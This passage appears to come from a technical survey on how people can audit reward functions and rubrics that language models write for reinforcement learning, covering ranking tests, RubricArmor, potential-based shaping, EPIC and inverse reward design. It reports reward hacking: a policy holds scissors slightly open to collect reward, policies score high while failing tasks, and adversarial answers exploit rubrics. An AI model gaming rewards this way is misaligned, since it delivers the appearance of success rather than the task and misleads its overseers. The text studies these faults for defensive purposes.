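A direct test would start with one human instruction. A model would write rubrics from it, a second model would train on those rubrics and write the next set, and so on for perhaps ten rounds. The researchers would compare every set of rubrics, and every model's behaviour, with the original instruction. They would also need a parallel series in which the first model writes all the rubrics, to separate the effect of changing writers from the effect of repeated training. They could find that the errors shrink. GPT-4 improved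 on human reward functions when it revised them, and a later model may correct its predecessor's mistakes more often than it adds its own.

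## How people can check objectives they did not write

A check can stop errors from building up over generations only if it compares the objective with something fixed and doesn't share the writer model's blind spots. People can provide such a check, but their time is limited. They save the most time by finding faults before training, when a fix means editing a few lines instead of repeating a training run.

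### Reading the code or rubric

Reading an objective takes minutes and needs no computing. Automatic tests such as HARBOR's gates can confirm that the code runs and that its terms add up, but the reader still has to check that each term matches its label. For code, the reader can do this by calculating the term at a few values. This would have shown that the penalty in Eureka's printed code shrinks as an object spins faster.

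A missing criterion is harder to spot than a wrong one, because nothing on the page draws attention to it. Missing criteria are common. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues compared rubrics from five model-based methods with rubrics that people had written for the same prompts. Depending on the method, the models' rubrics contained between 26% and 54% of the human criteria. Between 54% and 76% of the models' criteria matched nothing in the human rubrics. Some of these may be reasonable additions, but they give the reader more to check.

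In one example, a user asks for Java code that converts SQL database queries into MongoDB's format in "all the cases", which is not realistic. The human-written rubric required the answer to admit this and to state which queries it covers. The model's rubric required particular software libraries and treated "all the cases" as achievable, so an answer that falsely claimed to be complete scored higher. Someone checking the model's criteria one at a time could easily approve them. It is easier to notice what the criteria miss if the checker first writes down what a good answer must do and then reads the model's rubric.

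### Ranking behaviour people already understand

A reward function should score successful attempts above failed ones, and people can test this without training anything. Yang, Tong and colleagues (2026) did so in *Causal Reward World Models* with a real robot, which people steered by remote control through three tasks. They recorded 25 successful and 25 failed attempts at each task, which gave 625 pairs of one success and one failure per task.

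The test score is the share of pairs, each with one successful and one failed attempt, in which the success gets the higher reward. This is a standard statistic called the AUC (area under the curve). Suppose three successful attempts get rewards of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two failed ones get 0.6 and 0.2. Only one of the six pairs is in the wrong order (0.4 against 0.6), so the AUC is 5/6, or 83%. Random rewards would give an average AUC of 50%.

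| Reward functions | Pick up cube | Lift pot | Open scissors | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written without guidance | 62.5% | 47.9% | 51.3% | 53.9% |
| Written with guidance | 99.6% | 95.3% | 94.5% | 96.5% |

The guidance was a graph learned from data, not advice from people. The researchers trained policies in simulation with many different weightings of reward terms, recorded how well each policy did, and worked out from the results which quantities affect success. They gave the writer model this graph and told it to give zero weight to any term that had no path to success. When a language model drew up the graph from the task description alone, average success on six simulated tasks fell from 0.85 to 0.09.

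The real-robot test involved no training, so the 96.5% measures how well the rewards recognise success, not whether training on them would produce it. People also produced the failed attempts, and a policy in training may find other ways to fail. In one simulated task, a policy that earned reward for open scissors learned to hold them slightly open and collect reward without finishing the job. A ranking test exposes this only if the recordings include similar behaviour.

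The test also compares average reward per time step, but training adds rewards up. A failed attempt that earns 0.8 per step for 200 steps has a lower average than a success that earns 1 per step for 100 steps, but a higher total (160 against 100). Wang, Tang and colleagues warn that bonuses repeated at every step can favour delaying the end of a task. Comparing totals as well as averages would reveal this problem.

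People can also rank behaviours by preference instead of sorting them into successes and failures. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani and colleagues, 2025) introduces a score for how well a reward function agrees with such preferences. Muslimani and colleagues tested it with 11 people on the hungry-and-thirsty grid, where many of Booth and colleagues' participants had failed. With the score, people's success rate in choosing rewards that trained good policies rose by 41%, and they found the work less demanding. The study was small, and its participants chose between rewards instead of writing them, but people also choose when a model writes the candidates. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) points out that many other measures need access to the true reward, which designers rarely have.

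Rubrics can be checked in the same way. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) describes writing rubrics that should score passages by human experts above a model's versions of them. The gap was larger for well-written papers than for poor ones, which suggests that the rubrics measured quality, not just whether a person wrote the text. But a weak judge model could not distinguish expert writing from model writing in any of three fields. If a rubric fails this test, the problem may therefore be the judge rather than the rubric.

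### Searching for answers that exploit a rubric

RubricArmor, the repair method from Yang, Zhang and colleagues, looks for bad answers that a rubric would let through. Each round has two stages:

- **Attack.** A model writes an answer that meets every criterion but has a serious fault. The verifier confirms that the answer gets full marks, and a separate judge, which doesn't see the rubric, confirms that the fault is real and serious.
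- **Repair.** A model revises the rubric. The program accepts the revision only if the bad answer now fails at least one criterion and a reviewing model finds that the other valid criteria are intact.

The process runs for up to seven rounds and stops early if three in a row produce no accepted revision. Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested the finished rubrics on nine sets of paired answers. The better answer scored higher 70.11% of the time with unrepaired rubrics, 73.97% with the best competing method, and 77.09% with RubricArmor. On one group of tests, repair raised the average number of criteria only from 4.36 to 4.66.

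Most of the gain depended on writing out a complete bad answer. Accuracy was 71.69% when the attacker only described possible faults, and 72.80% when it wrote full answers without trying to make them bad. The benefit varied with the writer model. On the JudgeBench tests, accuracy rose from 62.10% to 73.63% with Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, but only from 85.40% to 86.29% with GLM-5.1.

The main weakness is that one model serves as attacker, judge, repairer and reviewer. If it lacks the medical knowledge to identify a false claim, it may neither use that claim in an attack nor flag it as a fault. Changing the judge can also change the result greatly, as Qin and colleagues found in their own stress test of rubrics. People could judge a sample of the attacks instead. For each attack, they would decide whether one answer is bad, which is easier than deciding whether a rubric is complete.

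### Rewards that cannot change the best policy

For reward functions, a developer can restrict what the model may add instead of inspecting every addition. People write a simple base reward, such as 1 for finishing the job, and the model may add only terms of the form that Ng and colleagues identified:

*F*(*s*, *s′*) = γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*).

Here Φ(*s*), the potential, is whatever number the model assigns to state *s*. Over a run of *T* steps, the discounted additions sum to

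[γΦ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀)] + γ[γΦ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₁)] + … = γᵀΦ(*s*_T) − Φ(*s*₀).

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. If the task never ends, γᵀ shrinks to zero and only −Φ(*s*₀) remains. That amount is the same for every policy that starts in *s*₀, so it can't change which policy is best.

Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9 and a robot moves from a state with potential 0 to one with potential 10 and back. The first step earns 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9. The second earns 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10, or −9 after discounting. The total is 0, so the robot gains nothing by circling.

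*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) restates the result that any addition not of this form will change the best policies for some base reward and some environment. Even a one-time bonus for reaching a milestone can do this.

If episodes end, the final potential remains in the sum. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) therefore adds the condition that every final state must have a potential of zero. This condition is easy to miss because a model that scores progress will naturally give the finish its highest score.

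In *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026) present a proof that a language model's progress scores can be wrong at any state without changing the best policy. They seem to have missed that this is guaranteed only if the program sets the final state's potential to zero. They checked the claim on a problem with three states, and the best policy stayed the same under all four sets of potentials they tried, but the printed values show that the final state kept a non-zero potential. In their problem, going straight to the goal is worth 0.9 and staying put forever is worth −1. With a potential of −3 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, going to the goal would be worth 0.9 − 0.81 × 3 = −1.53, so staying put would become the better policy.

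This approach takes little work because a reviewer needs to check only the form of the additions, not their content. A bad potential can still slow learning, and the guarantee protects the base reward even if that reward is wrong. The approach also doesn't help with rubrics, which are usually the whole objective rather than an addition to a base reward.

### Measuring the distance between two rewards

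Watching a trained system may not reveal that it has the wrong reward. Gleave and colleagues give the example of a user who prefers state A to B and B to C, while the reward ranks them A, C, B. The system goes to A, as it should. If A later becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the user's last choice.

Their measure, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), compares two reward functions directly, without training. It first removes any potential-based shaping by replacing each reward *R*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) with

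*R*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) + E[γ*R*(*s′*, *A*, *S′*) − *R*(*s*, *A*, *S′*) − γ*R*(*S*, *A*, *S′*)],

where *a* is the action taken, and E is an average over randomly drawn states *S* and *S′* and actions *A*. It then calculates the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a broad set of steps, and converts it into a distance:

distance = √((1 − ρ)/2).

The EPIC distance is 0 for rewards that always lead to the same best policies and 1 for exact opposites. If reaching A, B and C is worth 3, 2 and 1, but the written reward gives 3, 1 and 2, the adjustment subtracts the average from each value. When all three states are equally likely, the correlation and the distance are both 0.5. Both rewards rate A highest, so EPIC detects a difference that doesn't yet affect behaviour.

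A small distance also limits how much true reward the system can lose, even in a new environment. The loss is at most

16*K* × (size of the true reward) × distance / (1 − γ),

where *K* is at least 1 and grows if the comparison covered too few of the steps that the policies take. With γ at 0.99, the distance is multiplied by at least 1,600 times the size of the reward, so this guarantee is useful only for very small distances.

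The bigger obstacle is that EPIC needs a trusted reward to compare against. Developers who lack one can still compare a revision with the version people approved, or group a model's candidate rewards by similarity. Gleave and colleagues suggest that a large group is more likely to be right because several methods arrived at the same answer, but that reasoning is weaker when one language model wrote all the candidates. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) also notes that EPIC can test learned rewards on steps unlike any in their training data, where the rewards are inaccurate.

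### Checks during and after training

During training, people can track a separate measure that the model that wrote the objective never sees. If the reward rises while this measure stays flat or falls, the objective is probably at fault. Yang, Tong and colleagues compared the two for rewards that Eureka wrote for 20 simulated tasks. In 10.4% of cases, the policy earned a high reward but failed the task. In another 21.2%, both the reward and the success rate stayed near zero, which is easier to notice.

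The measure used to check an objective has to be one that was not used in the search for it. In Eureka, *F* picks the winning reward, so a high score on *F* is weak evidence that the reward covers anything *F* does not measure. The test of RubricArmor on HealthBench's harder questions is more independent, because the physicians' criteria were not used to write the rubrics or train the models. The table gives average scores for three small models trained on 2,000 general chat prompts.

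| Model | Before training | Best competing rubrics | RubricArmor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 25.2 | 26.6 | 27.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.9 | 30.8 | 32.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 35.3 | 37.2 | 37.9 |

RubricArmor came first in 13 of 15 comparisons on general chat benchmarks. Many of the margins are small, and the results include no measure of variation between training runs, but the gains did carry over to criteria the rubric writer had never seen.

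When an independent measure takes too many resources to use often, the self-internalization gap can indicate when to stop training, and Rubric Dropout can slow the decline, but neither shows what a rubric leaves out.

A judge from another model family can catch errors specific to the verifier. Yang, Zhang and colleagues regraded the same answers with five other verifiers, and the repaired rubrics beat the unrepaired ones with all five. But different families can share biases, and a judge can misapply a good rubric. In Zhang, Zhou and colleagues' experiments, judges with human-written rubrics still picked the wrong answer at least 15% of the time on average. One judge wrote that an answer lacked the complete code the rubric required, then chose it for its better explanation. Developers can estimate how often a judge errs by having experts grade a sample of the same answers.

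Finally, people can watch the trained system and decide whether to use it. They may notice things nobody thought to measure, such as an unnatural walk. Finding a fault this late wastes the most work, because the training is already done. Bad behavior may also come from the learning algorithm rather than the objective. And because people see the system in only some situations, they can miss faults that appear in others.

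### Treating the written reward as evidence

Even a reward that passes all these tests may give arbitrary values in situations its author never considered. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, address this by having the system treat the written reward as evidence of what its author wanted, not as a definition of it. They assume that an author is more likely to write a given reward if it leads to good behaviour in the training environment:

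P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true value of the resulting behaviour in training),

where β measures how good the author is at designing rewards. The system works backwards from the written reward to the true rewards that could explain it.

Suppose an engineer trains a delivery robot on maps that contain only grass and dirt, with a reward of −1 per step. The robot then encounters a red patch, which the written reward doesn't assign a separate value. A three-step route crosses the patch once, and a six-step route avoids it. Because no training map had a red patch, the written reward is equally consistent with a true value of −10 (lava), 0 (paint) or +10 (treasure).

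| True value of the red patch | Short route | Long route |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −13 | −6 |
| 0 | −3 | −6 |
| +10 | +7 | −6 |

A robot that takes the written reward literally picks the short route. So does one that averages over the three equally likely possibilities, because the average value of the patch is 0. To avoid the lava, the robot has to plan for the worst case, which is −13 on the short route and −6 on the long one. Planning this way also makes it pass up the treasure. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the person who wrote the reward about such cases will be key to using this method well.

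In simulated maps, robots that reasoned this way entered lava less often than robots that took the written reward literally, even when the reward's author had forgotten that lava might exist. Both kinds of robot did worse when a classifier had first sorted the terrain into familiar types. The literal robots did worse because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target. The others had a harder inference to make, since they had to find a simple reward that explained behaviour planned on the classifier's labels and also estimate how uncertain that reward was.

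*Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) assumes that the designer implicitly knows the true reward, which is a further problem when applying this approach to model-written rewards. An engineer may know the true reward, but a language model has only the engineer's instruction. If the model misread the instruction, its reward is evidence of the misreading, so the system would also need the instruction and some account of the mistakes models tend to make.

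### Reviewing thousands of objectives

A robot project may have one reward function to check, but training a chatbot can involve a separate rubric for every prompt. RubricHub has about 110,000 rubrics. Reading them all at five minutes each, which is fast for a rubric with 30 criteria, would take one person about 9,200 hours, or roughly five years of full-time work. Systems such as DR Tulu and EvoRubrics also write new criteria during training, so nobody can approve all the criteria before training starts.

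Reading a random sample is a good way to find common faults, but it can miss rare ones. If one rubric in five has the same fault, a sample of ten will include at least one example 89% of the time. If people read 300 rubrics and find nothing wrong, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% are faulty, but in a set of 110,000, 1% is still 1,100 rubrics. If the readers recognise only half of the faults they see, that upper limit doubles to 2,200.

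Reviewers can also look across a whole set of rubrics for patterns that no single rubric shows, such as RubricHub's heavy bias toward rewarding additions over correctness. It makes sense for them to first read the individual rubrics that cover dangerous subjects, those that an attacking model has exploited, and those on which judges from different model families disagree.

### Should people write objectives or only audit them?

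The best argument for having people write objectives is that models' rubrics fail mainly by leaving out criteria, the kind of error an auditor is most likely to miss. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues found that more computing didn't solve this. Sampling 32 rubrics per prompt instead of 4 slightly lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy, and stronger judge models gained almost as much from human-written rubrics as weaker ones did. Gemini 3 Flash picked the better answer 75.4% of the time when given just two randomly chosen human criteria per prompt, compared with 58.0% when using complete rubrics of its own. Dhole and Agichtein also found that models missed the detailed clinical criteria that physicians include.

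One reason to have people audit objectives rather than write them is that human-written rubrics are scarce and expensive, which led Gunjal and colleagues to have models write 7 to 20 criteria per prompt. People also write objectives unreliably, as the reward functions from Booth and colleagues' participants showed. Human-written rubrics are better for judging finished answers, but that advantage has not clearly carried over to training, where Gunjal and colleagues got nearly equal results from human-written and model-written rubrics. *Health-SCORE* (2026) reports that its scalable rubrics were an effective alternative to human-written ones for training health models.

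*Baichuan-M2* (2025) reports 92.7% consistency between a model's medical rubrics and those of clinical experts on 100 cases, but this figure is weaker evidence than it appears. The experts selected their rubrics from candidates that an automated pipeline had produced, so a criterion missing from every candidate could not count against the model. GPT-4.1, rather than a person, then judged the consistency.

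The evidence for auditing also depends on human writing, since both Health-SCORE and Gunjal and colleagues' HealthBench experiment used expert-written criteria to decide whether the training had worked. Someone also has to write the standard that an auditor checks against. None of these studies tested whether experts with a fixed number of hours achieve more by writing rubrics or by correcting a model's drafts.

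Until someone runs that comparison, the strongest case for having people write rubrics is in safety. On the safety questions in Zhang, Zhou and colleagues' benchmark, Gemini 3 Flash picked the better answer 25.3% of the time with its own rubrics, well below chance, and 91.3% with human ones. The human rubrics stated when a model should refuse, which Gemini's rubrics often left out. A few refusal rules can apply to thousands of prompts, so people can write those rules without writing every rubric.
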